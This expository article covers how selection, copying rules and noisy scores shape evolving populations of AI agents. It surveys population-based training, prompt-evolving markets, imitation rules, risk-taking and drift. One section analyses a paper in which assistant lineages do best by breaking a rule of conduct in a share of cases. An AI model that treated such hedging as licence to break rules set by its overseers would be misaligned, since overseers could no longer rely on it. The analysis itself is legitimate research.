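# Selection pressure and cultural transmission in populations of learning agents

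## How a simulated society of agents evolves

A simulated society is a population of software agents that act in a shared environment over many rounds. In many of these societies, the population changes as the simulation runs. Each agent acts and receives a score. The simulation then replaces agents that score poorly with new ones that use modified versions of the methods of agents that scored well, and the cycle repeats. The agents can be small neural networks or large language models. Some researchers run these simulations to produce better agents, while others study how competition changes a population that nobody directs.

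Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built something close to the simplest society of agents that can still evolve. Twenty agents, all running the same language model, answer one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. They differ only in their system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each task. Every agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer. In one version of the market, a wrong answer costs 500. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output (a word or a piece of one) costs 1, so an agent that uses the first-round average of 309 tokens loses 209 a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth. When an agent goes bankrupt, the program picks one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and the language model rewrites that survivor's prompt with some variation to create a replacement.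 The agents never find out what the market pays for, get no feedback and have no memory.

The loop is older than language models. Evolutionary game theory had already dropped the assumption that players reason about a game, and let payoffs decide which strategies multiply. The timeline in *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) dates Robert Axelrod's computer tournament for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate, to the early 1980s. Christopher Langton's programme of artificial life followed late in that decade, with model worlds such as Tierra, where programs copy themselves and compete for computer time. In 1996 Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape added migration, inheritance and markets. Researchers studying culture reached the same idea from a different starting point. In *Machine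 culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argued that intelligent machines now alter all three processes that drive cultural change (variation, transmission and selection). They used "machine culture" to mean culture that machines mediate or generate, and most of their examples concern exchanges between machines and people. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, applied the framework to a society made up entirely of language-model agents, and the 2026 experiments build on their work.

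### Lewontin's three conditions

Calling this "evolution" could be a loose analogy. It isn't, at least on the definition that biologists cite most often. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ (variation).
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction).
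3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance).

While these conditions hold, the population will change. Lewontin deliberately left the mechanism of inheritance open, so it can be cultural as well as genetic. The argument doesn't require scarcity either. Two bacterial strains growing in excess broth undergo selection if one divides faster.

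In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) looked for counterexamples to the standard summaries of the theory, and several of his corrections matter for artificial populations. It is enough for the trait itself to be inherited. If tall parents have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproduction. The resemblance can also be loose. Offspring only have to be more like their parents than like randomly chosen members of the parents' generation, so a language model that rewrites a prompt quite freely may still preserve enough of it. Variation need not be random. Godfrey-Smith also sees no theoretical importance in the distinction between natural and artificial selection, so the theory still applies when a designer writes the scoring rule.

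If a disease kills one type of individual faster than another, the mix of types shifts even though nobody has reproduced. Some call this culling only a part of evolution by natural selection, and Godfrey-Smith largely agrees. Similarly, when a designer deletes the worst five of twenty agents and adds none, the average rises once, but the best agent is no better than before. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) addresses this problem in a population of prompts that all run on one frozen model. Average performance there can rise merely because selection discards the weaker founding prompts, so it is more informative to check whether the population ever outperforms its best founder.

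Reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, offers a clear case that meets all three conditions. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained between 10 and 80 agents side by side. Each had its own weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) and its own training settings, such as the size of each adjustment. After every one to ten million steps, the procedure compared an agent's rewards from the last ten episodes with those of the others. In one version of the rule, if the agent was in the bottom 20%, the procedure replaced its weights and settings with those of a random agent in the top 20%, then multiplied each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2. On 15 levels of a 3D game environment, the best agent's average score was 106% of human performance, compared with 93%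 in an equally large population that only tried random settings.

Language-model agents usually keep their weights fixed and pass on text. Vallinder and Hughes had 12 agents play the Donor Game, in which one agent gives up some of a resource and its partner receives twice that amount. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and final scores as advice and wrote their own strategies. The cycle ran for ten generations.

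| Population | What varies | What a newcomer inherits | What decides survival and copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population based training (Jaderberg and colleagues) | Network weights and training settings | One agent's weights, plus its settings in altered form | Reward over the last ten episodes |
| Arithmetic market (Pilgrim and colleagues) | System prompts | One agent's prompt, which the model rewrites | Bankruptcy, then profit per round |
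| Donor Game (Vallinder and Hughes) | Written strategies | Advice from all six survivors | Resources at the end of the game |

### Learning, copying and selection

A simulated society of agents can adapt through different processes. Learning changes a single agent during its own life. Copying spreads a method from one agent to another. Selection changes the make-up of the population because agents with some traits leave more copies of themselves than others, and this can happen without any individual agent changing.

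The arithmetic market illustrates selection without learning, because no individual agent could get better at arithmetic. Where wrong answers cost money, average accuracy across ten runs still rose from 37% in the first round to 94% in the last. Some of the rise may come from the rewriting step, since the language model might make prompts longer and more careful whichever parent it starts from. Such a systematic shift in a trait during copying is called a copying bias, and Pilgrim and colleagues ran a control with random removal and random parents to estimate it.

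Population based training runs learning and selection together at different speeds. Between comparisons, each network improves by gradient descent, which adjusts its weights in small steps. The two processes can have different objectives. When Jaderberg and colleagues applied the method to translation, gradient descent optimised the ordinary training objective, while selection was based on BLEU, a measure of translation quality that training usually cannot optimise directly. They also found that copying both weights and settings worked better than copying either alone.

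Brinkmann and colleagues refer to copying as social learning, meaning learning influenced by observing others or their products. Its opposite is individual learning. The Go program AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case, having played 4.9 million games against itself in three days with no human games to imitate. Human players, by contrast, learned from an earlier version, AlphaGo. The quality of their decisions had barely changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. The improvement came partly from copying the program's moves and partly from finding moves that neither earlier humans nor AlphaGo had played.

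Copying becomes selection when agents prefer to imitate some agents over others. If they choose at random whom to imitate, a method becomes more common only by luck. In payoff-biased copying, agents favour those with higher scores, so some methods spread at the expense of others even if no agent ever leaves the population. It therefore makes sense to define an agent's fitness as the number of copies or imitators it leaves in the next generation. In the textbook chapter *Reproduction and transformation*, an individual whom four others copy has a cultural fitness of four, whatever the merits of what they copied.

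### Inheritance without genes

Genes pass from parent to child with high fidelity. Vallinder and Hughes list three ways culture differs: any member of the population can be a source, the copy can be rough, and intelligent agents often choose and design what they pass on. In their simulation, each new agent has six survivors as sources. It also reasons step by step about what would succeed before writing its strategy, so the strategy can contain a deliberate improvement that none of the survivors had.

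Researchers use the terms "genetic" and "cultural" inconsistently. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes methods that treat prompts as genes, with a language model merging two parent prompts or varying one. Pilgrim and colleagues note that one could equally regard their prompts as carriers of culture. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls changes to an AI system's design genetic and the build-up of reusable data cultural. The label matters less than how many sources a newcomer can draw on and whether whoever makes the copy is trying to improve it. The rewriting model in the arithmetic market had no information about what the market rewarded. At the opposite extreme, Promptbreeder, which the survey describes, evolves both the prompts and the instructions for rewriting them.

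*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare how quickly a population adapts to a changed environment under three kinds of evolution. It measures speed as the number of generations the population needs to recover most of the growth lost to ill-suited behaviour. In Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour stays fixed, so the population adapts only as well-suited lineages spread (a lineage is all the agents that descend by copying from one founder). This can take arbitrarily long if those lineages start out rare. In Lamarckian evolution, agents learn and their offspring inherit what they learned, so adaptation no longer depends on rare founders. Population based training works this way, since the copied weights contain everything the source has learned so far. In what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, an agent produces several variants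 of itself, evaluates them and keeps the best. This is the fastest of the three if learning is effective enough. More variants always help, though on hard problems the gain approaches a limit.

These theorems describe a world with two possible actions, so the ranking is probably more trustworthy than any particular rate. Learning can also speed up evolution even when offspring inherit none of what their parents learned. This is the Baldwin effect, for which Lo and Zhao cite Hinton and Nowlan (1987) and Ackley and Littman (1991).

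### Noisy scores and misdirected scores

Everything so far takes the score for granted. In practice the designer cares about an agent's quality, meaning how well it would do on average at the thing the designer wants, and nobody observes quality directly. Suppose a designer runs 20 agents and that, for each of them,

score = quality + random error.

Suppose quality averages 50 across the population with a standard deviation of 10, and the scoring error is bell-shaped, with an average of zero and the same standard deviation. After each round of scoring, the designer replaces the five lowest-scoring agents with altered copies of the five highest-scoring ones. Agent A has a quality of 60 and agent B a quality of 55. If A's error is −4 and B's is +6, they score 56 and 61, and B ranks above A. With errors of this size, B outscores A about 36% of the time.

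Such a score is noisy, meaning that it is right on average but has random error on any one occasion. Averaging 100 independent rounds reduces the standard deviation of the error from 10 to 1, and B then almost never outranks A.

Luck can help a population when an agent learns from it. Jaderberg and colleagues observed that when an agent got lucky in exploring its environment, its weights spread quickly and the whole population benefited. An agent that finds a hidden reward by chance and learns from it has improved, and its copies keep the improvement. But if an agent scores high only because it had ten easy episodes before the comparison, the score is noise and copying the agent passes on no improvement.

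A misdirected score measures something other than quality. Suppose agent C has a quality of 40 and always gives short answers, and the scoring rule adds 25 points to every short answer. C then averages 65 and beats A in the long run, and more measurement makes its lead more certain.

The token-charging version of the arithmetic market is a real example of a wrong evaluation target, assuming the designer wants correct answers. The charges contained no measurement error, because the program counted tokens. Token use fell from 309 to 160 per answer, as expected, but accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%, because the prompts that saved tokens suppressed the working that leads to right answers. In their model, Lo and Zhao derive the general result that when the evaluation target is wrong, extra search only speeds up convergence on the wrong behaviour, while measured performance keeps improving.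 By the same logic, random error in a misdirected score can help, because it slows the population's movement in the wrong direction.

Selecting on a stand-in measure can still work, though. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained image generators, they selected on a measure that was related to the quality measure they planned to report but took less computation, partly to keep the population from overfitting the reported one. The reported measure also improved, from 6.45 to 6.89.

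## Rules for removing and copying agents, and the risks they reward

The same scores can produce different populations under different rules for removing and copying agents. Some rules use only an agent's rank, some use a running total of its scores, and some use the gap between two agents' scores. Rules also differ in selection strength, which is how much a difference in score changes an agent's chance of surviving or being copied.

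### From a score to a copy

The simplest rule ranks the agents, keeps a top fraction and fills the empty places with copies of the survivors. Breeders call this truncation selection. An agent just above the cut-off fares as well as one far above it, and keeping a smaller fraction makes selection stronger. When the designer keeps the top 10%, each survivor fills an average of ten places in the next generation, counting its own, compared with about 1.1 when the designer keeps the top 90%. A variant removes only the agents at the bottom and replaces each with a copy of one of the top few. Population based training works this way, and the middle 60% of its networks are neither replaced nor copied.

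Under a bankruptcy rule, each agent's results raise or lower its balance, and the program removes the agent when its balance reaches zero, regardless of its rank. The program may remove five agents in one round and none in the next. If every agent comes to earn reliably more than it spends, removal stops and so does selection. A larger starting balance makes the rule weaker. An agent that loses 100 units a round lasts ten rounds if it starts with 1,000 units and a hundred rounds if it starts with 10,000. The arithmetic market combined this rule with copying from the top five agents.

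Evolutionary theorists often use the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran described in 1958. At each step, the process draws one agent to copy, with probability proportional to its fitness, and one agent to delete, regardless of fitness. The copy replaces the deleted agent, so the population size stays constant. If scores serve directly as fitness, adding a positive constant to every score weakens selection. An agent with a score of 2 is twice as likely to be copied as an agent with a score of 1, but only about 1% more likely if the designer adds 100 to every score.

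Luck plays a large part in a Moran process. If one agent in a population of N is r times as fit as the rest, its descendants eventually take over with probability

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

In a population of 20, an agent with a 10% fitness advantage has about an 11% chance of taking over, compared with 5% for an agent with no advantage. So even when the designer knows for certain that one agent is better, its lineage usually dies out.

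The Fermi rule, which borrows its formula from physics, compares agents in pairs. Agent i looks at a random peer j and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(πj − πi))),

where π is an agent's payoff and β sets the selection strength. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, used this rule to simulate 512 users who imitate one another's AI assistants. They scaled payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and set β to 1. If the peer is ahead by 0.1, the chance of copying is about 0.525, barely better than a coin flip. If the peer is ahead by 1, the largest gap possible, the chance is about 0.73. The rule also works in reverse: an agent with the best possible payoff that meets one with the worst still adopts the worse method 27% of the time.

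Small advantages add up even when their effect looks this weak. In a large population, if one method's payoff stays 0.1 above its rival's, the ratio of its users to the rival's grows by about 5% per generation. The method needs roughly 92 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half, and Willis and colleagues ran their simulations for 2,000. As β approaches zero, agents copy half the time whatever the payoffs, and the population changes only by drift, the effect of chance differences in who leaves copies. With a very large β, an agent copies almost any peer that is even slightly ahead. At β = 4, the largest gap gives a 0.98 probability of copying. The outcome of the 512-user simulation was sensitive to β.

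### Why copying the top spreads risk-taking

Suppose a population contains equal numbers of two types of agent. Both types have bell-shaped score distributions with a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first type and 2 for the second. The spread comes from how the agents behave (the second type might bet on long shots, for example), not from error in measuring a fixed quality. A designer who cares only about average performance has no reason to prefer either type.

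About 16% of the riskier type score above +2, compared with only 2.3% of the safer type. The riskier type therefore accounts for about 87% of the scores above +2 and, by symmetry, about 87% of those below −2. Whether it becomes more or less common depends on whether the rule acts more heavily on the top or the bottom of the ranking.

| Whom the designer removes | Whom the designer copies | Riskier type's share after one round, from 50% |
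|---|---|---|
| Agents below −2 | Random survivors | 46% |
| Agents below −2 | Agents above +2 | 50% |
| The lower half | Random survivors | 50% |
| The lower half | Agents above +2 | 69% |
| The lower 80% | Random survivors | 70% |

In the second row, the two effects cancel. With 1,000 agents of each type, the designer removes about 159 risky agents and 23 safe ones. Of the 182 copies that replace them, about 159 (87%) are risky. Population based training has the same symmetry because it removes the bottom fifth and copies the top fifth. With these two types, the riskier one would make up about 70% of both fifths.

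In the fourth row, risky agents come to outnumber safe ones. Removing the lower half eliminates 500 agents of each type, because half of each type scores below average. But 875 of the 1,000 copies are risky, so the population ends the round with 1,375 risky agents and 625 safe ones. Two more rounds raise the risky share to 81% and then 89%. Over the three rounds, average performance doesn't change, but the share of agents above +2 rises from 9% to 14%, so a designer who looks only at the top scorers would think the population was improving.

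The riskier type can spread even when it is worse on average. If its average is −0.5 instead of 0, the same rule still raises its share from 50% to about 63% in one round. When the designer removes the lower half, the riskier type loses more agents than the safer type, but it supplies 82% of the copies.

Removing only the very worst agents favors caution instead, and bankruptcy does this as long as agents make money on average. Suppose a cautious agent wins 1 unit with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 1, while a bold agent wins 2 units with probability 0.55 and otherwise loses 2. Both gain 0.2 units a round on average. Starting from a balance of 10 units, the cautious agent has a 1.7% chance of ever going bankrupt, and the bold agent has a 37% chance.

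The effect reverses when the average agent is losing money. An agent that loses exactly 1 unit a round goes bankrupt in round ten. An agent that wins 8 with probability 0.1 and loses 2 otherwise also loses 1 a round on average, but about 22% of such agents are still solvent after round ten. The survivors are therefore the agents that gambled and got lucky. If newcomers also copy the most profitable survivors, removal and copying both favour gambling.

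A rule that hands out copies in direct proportion to score, as the Moran process does, is nearly neutral toward risk unless the population is small. In a population of 20, 19 agents might always score 1 while a gambler scores 0 or 2 with equal chance. When the gambler wins, its own score raises the total to 21, so its chance of being the next parent is 2/21 rather than 2/20. Averaged over wins and losses, its chance is 4.8%, against 5% for an agent that always scores 1. That is a relative penalty of about 5%, which shrinks to 0.1% with 1,000 agents.

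*Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (2013) considers whether natural selection could explain why people dislike gambles with fair odds. Its model has an infinite range of gambles, each paying 1/χ with probability χ, so the average payoff is always 1. Selection can favour the safest choice in small populations, but the paper cites Gillespie's work from the 1970s to argue that a population of 1,000 is probably already too large for caution to become the dominant strategy.

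### Imitating one peer at a time

A designer may want an imitation rule that raises average payoffs whatever gambles the agents face. *Why Imitate, and If So, How?* (Schlag, 1998) shows that the best such rule, when each agent sees the result of just one other, is proportional imitation. Under this rule, an agent never copies someone who did worse, and copies someone who did better with a probability proportional to how much better they did.

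The rule ignores risk because the net flow between methods depends only on their mean payoffs. Suppose some agents use method A and others method B. When an A-user samples a B-user with a higher payoff, it switches with probability σ times the gap, where σ is a constant small enough to keep the probability below one. B-users switch to A in the same way. Each type is equally likely to sample the other, so the net flow from A to B is proportional to the average of (B's payoff − A's payoff). This average equals the difference between the two mean payoffs, however widely the payoffs vary. In a large population the result is close to the replicator dynamic, the standard equation in which a strategy grows in proportion to its lead over the average payoff. In a follow-up, *Which one should I imitate?*, Schlag (1996) let individuals observe two others and found that a variant of the same rule was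 optimal.

The Fermi rule with β = 1 and payoffs between 0 and 1 is nearly proportional in this sense. Higher values of β are not, and they can change which method spreads. Suppose a safe method always pays 0.5, while a risky one pays 0.6 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.48. At β = 1 the safe method slowly gains ground. At β = 4 the risky method gains despite its lower average, because it is ahead in 80% of comparisons and the stronger rule gives too little weight to the size of its occasional collapse. A rule that looks only at who is ahead favours methods that usually win narrowly. This differs from the mistake of copying the top, which favours methods that sometimes win enormously.

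People seem to prefer copying the most successful. In Offerman and Schotter's *Imitation and luck* (2009), participants made a risky decision after seeing what others had chosen in the same situation and how it had turned out. Many copied the highest earners, although luck explained much of the difference in earnings. In one task, the takeover game, a buyer bids for a firm whose value only the seller knows. In the standard version, the firm is worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller, but the seller accepts only bids above the firm's value to the seller, so every positive bid loses money on average. The largest profits still go to buyers who bid high and happen to get a valuable firm. Someone who copies the most profitable buyer therefore learns to bid high, which loses the most money on average.

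Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, showed that the agents with the very best records can be less skilled on average than those just below them. In their model, one success can make the next more likely, and this effect is stronger for some agents than for others. An agent whose results depend heavily on earlier ones can turn a lucky start into an extreme record. In an accompanying experiment, participants who saw the players' records still took the top scorers to be the most skilled.

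The effect is stronger still if the agents whose luck compounds are also less skilled. Suppose a steady agent wins each of ten rounds independently with probability 0.6, while a streaky agent wins all ten or loses all ten on one fair coin flip. The steady agent is better, averaging six wins to the streaky agent's five, but it wins all ten only 0.6% of the time, while the streaky agent does so half the time. In a population with equal numbers of each, about 99% of perfect records belong to streaky agents. Every record of six to nine wins belongs to a steady agent, so a designer would do better here to copy the second-best performers.

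### Shocks that hit a whole lineage

So far we have assumed that each agent's luck is independent of the others'. This is often wrong for software, because copies of one prompt on one model share weaknesses, and the same change in the tasks can hurt all of them in the same round. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats such correlated failures as systematic risk, a term from finance. Risk that strikes individuals separately is called idiosyncratic.

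Suppose a strategy multiplies its copies by 2 in a good generation and by 0.4 in a bad one, the two are equally likely, and all copies go through them together. The average multiplier is 1.2, so the lineage's expected size grows by 20% a generation. But the lineage typically shrinks by about 11% a generation, because one good and one bad generation together multiply it by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the long-run rate is the geometric mean, √0.8, or about 0.89. After 100 generations, a few very lucky histories raise the expected size to about 80 million times the starting size, yet the lineage is smaller than when it began in nine cases out of ten.

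If each copy's luck were independent, a large lineage would grow by about the average factor of 1.2 every generation. The two cases differ only in how correlated the copies' luck is.

A lineage can also hedge by having a share α of its copies take this gamble while the rest follow a safe strategy that exactly replaces itself. The lineage then grows by a factor of 1 + α in good generations and 1 − 0.6α in bad ones. Growth is fastest when α is one third, at about 3.3% a generation, even though the lineage would shrink if every copy gambled and stay the same size if every copy played safe. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021) analyses similar mixtures, in which part of the population takes an option with common risk and the rest take a safe one. The geometric mean again gives the long-run growth rate.

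Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, built a general theory on this effect. In their model an individual lives for one generation, chooses between actions a and b, leaves some number of offspring and dies. Its type is f, the probability that it chooses a, and its offspring inherit f unchanged. The world is in state 1 with probability p and in state 2 otherwise, and the number of offspring depends on both the action and the state. If everyone in a generation faces the same state, a large population of type f has the long-run growth rate

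p log(f·a₁ + (1 − f)·b₁) + (1 − p) log(f·a₂ + (1 − f)·b₂),

where a₁ is the number of offspring that action a yields in state 1, and so on. The example above is the case with a₁ = 2, a₂ = 0.4, b₁ = b₂ = 1 and p = ½.

Types with lower growth rates become exponentially rare compared with the fastest-growing type. Under systematic risk, the individuals of that winning type may do worse on average than those of another type. Under idiosyncratic risk, the type that grows fastest is also the one whose individuals do best on average. Brennan and Lo proposed this selection process as a common origin for risk aversion, loss aversion, randomised choice and other behaviours found in organisms from ants to people. Lo and Zhao used the same model to derive adaptation speeds for Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution.

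### An agent with two objectives

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, applied the model to an AI agent that must sometimes choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. Their example is an assistant that receives a request for a document and can send or withhold it. In each generation the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies, and the others leave none.

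Say the environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, because it then succeeds 80% of the time. A lineage that does so disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct, after five generations on average. If a share f of the copies choose the task, the growth rate is

log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f),

and this is highest at f = 0.8. The best lineage divides its copies in the same proportions as the rewards, a pattern known as probability matching. Its members succeed only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Errors in the division are costly over time: a lineage at 0.9 instead of 0.8 would typically be about 1% of the size of the best lineage after 100 generations.

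The result depends heavily on the all-or-nothing rule. Brennan and colleagues calculate that if copies that break the rule of conduct keep 10% of their offspring, the best share of copies choosing the task rises from 80% to 89%. If they keep 20%, the best lineage always chooses the task, even though the environment still rewards conduct a fifth of the time. The best share also rises from 80% to 88% if all copies face the same verdict in only half of the generations and are judged independently in the rest. A platform-wide policy therefore creates a stronger case for hedging than thousands of customers who each judge their own assistant.

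A lineage starts without information about the reward frequencies, so the paper also compares two ways of reaching the right share. One gives the task and the rule fixed weights. With any positive weight on the task, a valuable enough task will override the rule, even in situations where people never reward that choice. The other counts how often each action earned a reward in each kind of situation and chooses actions in those proportions. In a simulated environment with 144 kinds of situation, 60 of which never rewarded the task, the lineage lost about 7% of its potential growth factor per generation with the best fixed weights and, after 20,000 generations, about 0.5% with the counting policy.

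Selection can make a population match the counting policy even if no lineage in it learns or changes its behaviour. The population starts with many lineages whose fixed shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each generation multiplies the size of every lineage by how well its share fits the outcome. After n generations, k of which rewarded the task, the average share across the population is (k + 1)/(n + 2), the same share an agent that kept count would choose.

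A lineage can also lose what it learns this way. Suppose the agent has met a situation 100 times, with conduct rewarded every time, and then enters a test environment that rewards only task completion. It takes another 100 encounters before half its copies choose the task, but an evaluator who checks one decision per encounter would probably see the first breach within 12. If the agent's memory fades by 10% with each encounter, half its copies choose the task within seven encounters, however long the earlier training lasted. A built-in prohibition doesn't wear off, but it is fatal to the lineage if the designer was mistaken. If people reward the forbidden action 5% of the time, the lineage lasts 20 encounters on average.

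Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in the simulated environment. Networks that learned to predict which action would earn the reward, while rehearsing their whole history, came close to probability matching. Networks that learned by trial and error from their own rewards moved towards always taking the more frequently rewarded action, which is the best choice for a single copy but ruinous for the lineage. Ordinary reinforcement learning and selection among lineages can therefore favour conflicting behaviour even when both respond to the same rewards. The paper proposes a similar experiment on a language model but does not run one.

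The theory also assumes a lineage so large that the share of copies making each choice exactly matches the probability of that choice. A society of twenty copies can hedge against common shocks but has almost no protection against rare ones. If each copy chooses the task with probability 0.8, there is about a 1% chance that all twenty choose it, which is a tolerable risk. But if the environment rewards the alternative only once in a hundred generations, and each copy chooses it with probability 0.01 to match, there is an 82% chance that none of them has chosen it when that generation comes.

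## What random error in the score does to selection

An agent's copies inherit its tendency to take risks, but not the measurement error in its score. If an agent scored well partly by luck, its copies will therefore tend to score worse than it did. The size of the drop depends on how much of the variation in scores was due to luck.

### Reliability and the gain per generation

Suppose quality varies across the population with variance τ², and the scoring error averages zero, has variance σ² and is unrelated to quality. The variances then add up, and the share of the variation in scores that reflects quality is the reliability:

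reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Geneticists use a similar ratio, heritability, for the share of variation in a trait that comes from genes. If quality and error are both bell-shaped, an agent that scores d points above average is better than average by reliability × d, on expectation. Averaging this over all the agents that the designer keeps gives the breeder's equation:

true gain = reliability × the winners' lead in score.

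The lead is the winners' average score minus the population's average. This form of the equation assumes perfect inheritance. If a rewriting step preserves only half of a parent's advantage, the gain halves.

If true quality has a standard deviation of τ = 2 points and random error has a standard deviation of σ = 4 points, reliability is 4/20, or 0.2, and scores have a standard deviation of about 4.5. The top half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so if the designer keeps the top half of a large population, the agents kept score about 3.6 points above average, but their true quality is only about 0.7 points above average.

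| Share of agents the designer keeps | Winners' lead in score | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 11.9 | 2.4 |

Over a single generation, harsher selection always produces a larger gain, but selection also reduces the variation in quality that later rounds depend on. Keeping the top half reduces the variance in quality from 4 to about 3.5, so a second round gains closer to 0.6 points unless alterations made during copying add new variation.

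If the designer tests the same winners again, their average lead drops from 3.6 points to 0.7, although none of them has changed. This is regression to the mean. The losing half would improve by 2.9 points on a second test, so a designer who retrained the losers between tests could mistakenly credit the retraining with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

The winner's curse is the same effect for the top-scoring agent. Among 20 agents, the top scorer's measured score is about 8.3 points above average, but its true ability is only 1.7 points above. Among 100 agents, these gaps are 11.2 and 2.2 points. Testing more agents therefore raises the best recorded score, even if the agents are no better than before.

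### Picking the better of two agents

The difference between two scores contains two errors, so its error has a standard deviation of σ√2. If one agent is truly better by Δ points, it scores higher with probability

Φ(Δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 4, a two-point gap gives the better agent a 64% chance of winning after one test each. Sixteen tests each reduce the error in the averages from 4 points to 1, and the chance rises to 92%.

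Halving the gap between two agents quadruples the number of tests needed to detect it. To pick the better agent 95% of the time, the designer needs about 22 tests per agent for a two-point gap, 87 for one point and almost 350 for half a point. The survivors also tend to become more alike over time, so the designer has to detect smaller and smaller gaps.

### Drift in small populations

Chance also affects which agents leave copies. In the Moran process, a neutral variant that starts as one agent in 20 takes over with probability 5%, because one of the 20 lineages must eventually replace all the others and each has the same chance. A variant with a 5% fitness advantage takes over about 7.6% of the time, and one with a 5% disadvantage still takes over 2.9% of the time.

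In a population of 1,000, the neutral variant spreads to the whole population 0.1% of the time, the better one 4.8% of the time, and the worse one almost never. So the same advantage makes a variant about 1.5 times as likely as a neutral one to take over in the small population, and 48 times as likely in the large one.

As a rule of thumb, selection cannot distinguish two variants when their relative difference in fitness is smaller than 1/N, where N is the effective population size. Tomoko Ohta built her nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution (1973) on this limit, and Michael Lynch later called it the drift barrier. The effective population size can be far below the number of agents. If a designer keeps two of 20 agents and makes ten copies of each, two randomly chosen copies have the same parent almost half the time, and drift is about as strong as in a population of two.

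Scoring error raises the drift barrier by weakening the link between quality and fitness. With a cut at the median score and σ = 4, each extra point of quality raises an agent's expected number of copies by about 20%. In a population of 20, drift therefore outweighs selection for improvements smaller than about a quarter of a point. Averaging sixteen tests per agent would lower this limit to about 0.06 points. Using the same number of tests to score 320 agents once each would lower it to about 0.016 points, but an improvement that small would take thousands of generations to spread.

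### Whether the drift barrier changes what evolution builds

*Selection As Noisy Channel*, a blog post that reframes classical results from population genetics, treats selection as a channel that carries information from the environment into the population. A variant that starts at a share p₀ of the population needs −ln p₀ units of information to take over, which is about 3 units if it starts in one agent in 20. The effective population size limits how much information the channel can carry each generation.

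A sequel posted on LessWrong in 2026 argues that lineages will evolve to use this limited capacity well, and that this affects what evolves. It also claims that noise can make evolution behave as if it looked ahead. Suppose a trait lowers fitness by 1% now but raises it by 10% once the environment changes. In a population of 10 to 100, the loss is below the drift barrier and the gain is above it. With 50 agents, a variant that lowers fitness by 1% takes over about 1.5% of the time, compared with 2% for a neutral one, so the loss barely matters.

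This partly works, but the barrier only stops selection from removing the trait. Until the benefit arrives, selection doesn't favor the trait either, and it will usually be lost by chance first. The post describes its derivation as heuristic.

Its main example is also weaker than it looks. One tribe lives in gardens, where it multiplies tenfold in 99% of generations and is wiped out by plague in the rest. Another lives on a heath, where it always multiplies by 1.1. The heath tribe wins in the long run, for the same reasons that favour hedging against shared shocks. But Brennan and Lo derived hedging for very large populations, where drift plays no part. If the two tribes compete for a fixed number of places, the heath tribe's share falls about ninefold in each good generation, a disadvantage too large for noise to protect it from selection. Even starting with a million members, it would probably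 be gone within eight generations, long before the first plague.

The post's more original claim is about why many biological networks pass a large number of inputs and outputs through a small central core. A pathway whose own effect on fitness is too small for selection to tune has a larger effect if it acts through the core. Sharing the core somewhat reduces the pathways' independent control but makes them easier to improve. The post acknowledges a rival explanation, that such networks also evolve when the signal they process is simple and regulation carries a fitness penalty.

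The post also argues that conflict inside an organism can persist when it reduces the organism's fitness by less than the barrier. Suppose a genetic element gains a fitness advantage s over its rivals and reduces its host's fitness by the same amount. If there are 10,000 such elements but only 100 hosts, selection among elements favours any s above 0.01%, while selection among hosts cannot reliably remove the element until s exceeds 1%. The post describes the remaining conflict as a useful source of variation. For example, introns, stretches of DNA that began as parasites, probably gave cells some of their later machinery for splicing genes.

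The drift barrier is well established. It is harder to show that selection favours a trait than that selection cannot remove it. Being easier to improve is a fitness advantage, but usually a small and delayed one, and selection can act on it only if it exceeds the same barrier. The post claims only that such effects can exist in principle, which seems about right.

### More tests, more agents or more generations

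According to the breeder's equation, a designer with a fixed number of tests gains more by testing each agent once and running more generations than by testing each agent repeatedly. With k tests per agent, the error variance falls to σ²/k. In the running example, sixteen tests per agent double the gain per generation, from 0.7 points to 1.4, but the same number of tests would be enough for sixteen generations with one test per agent. Even a perfect test would multiply the gain per generation by only √5, or about 2.2.

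With a fixed total number of tests, testing each agent k times multiplies the gain per generation by at most √k but divides the number of generations by k. Running more generations therefore produces a larger total gain than repeating tests, as long as producing new agents takes no resources and copying keeps supplying enough variation.

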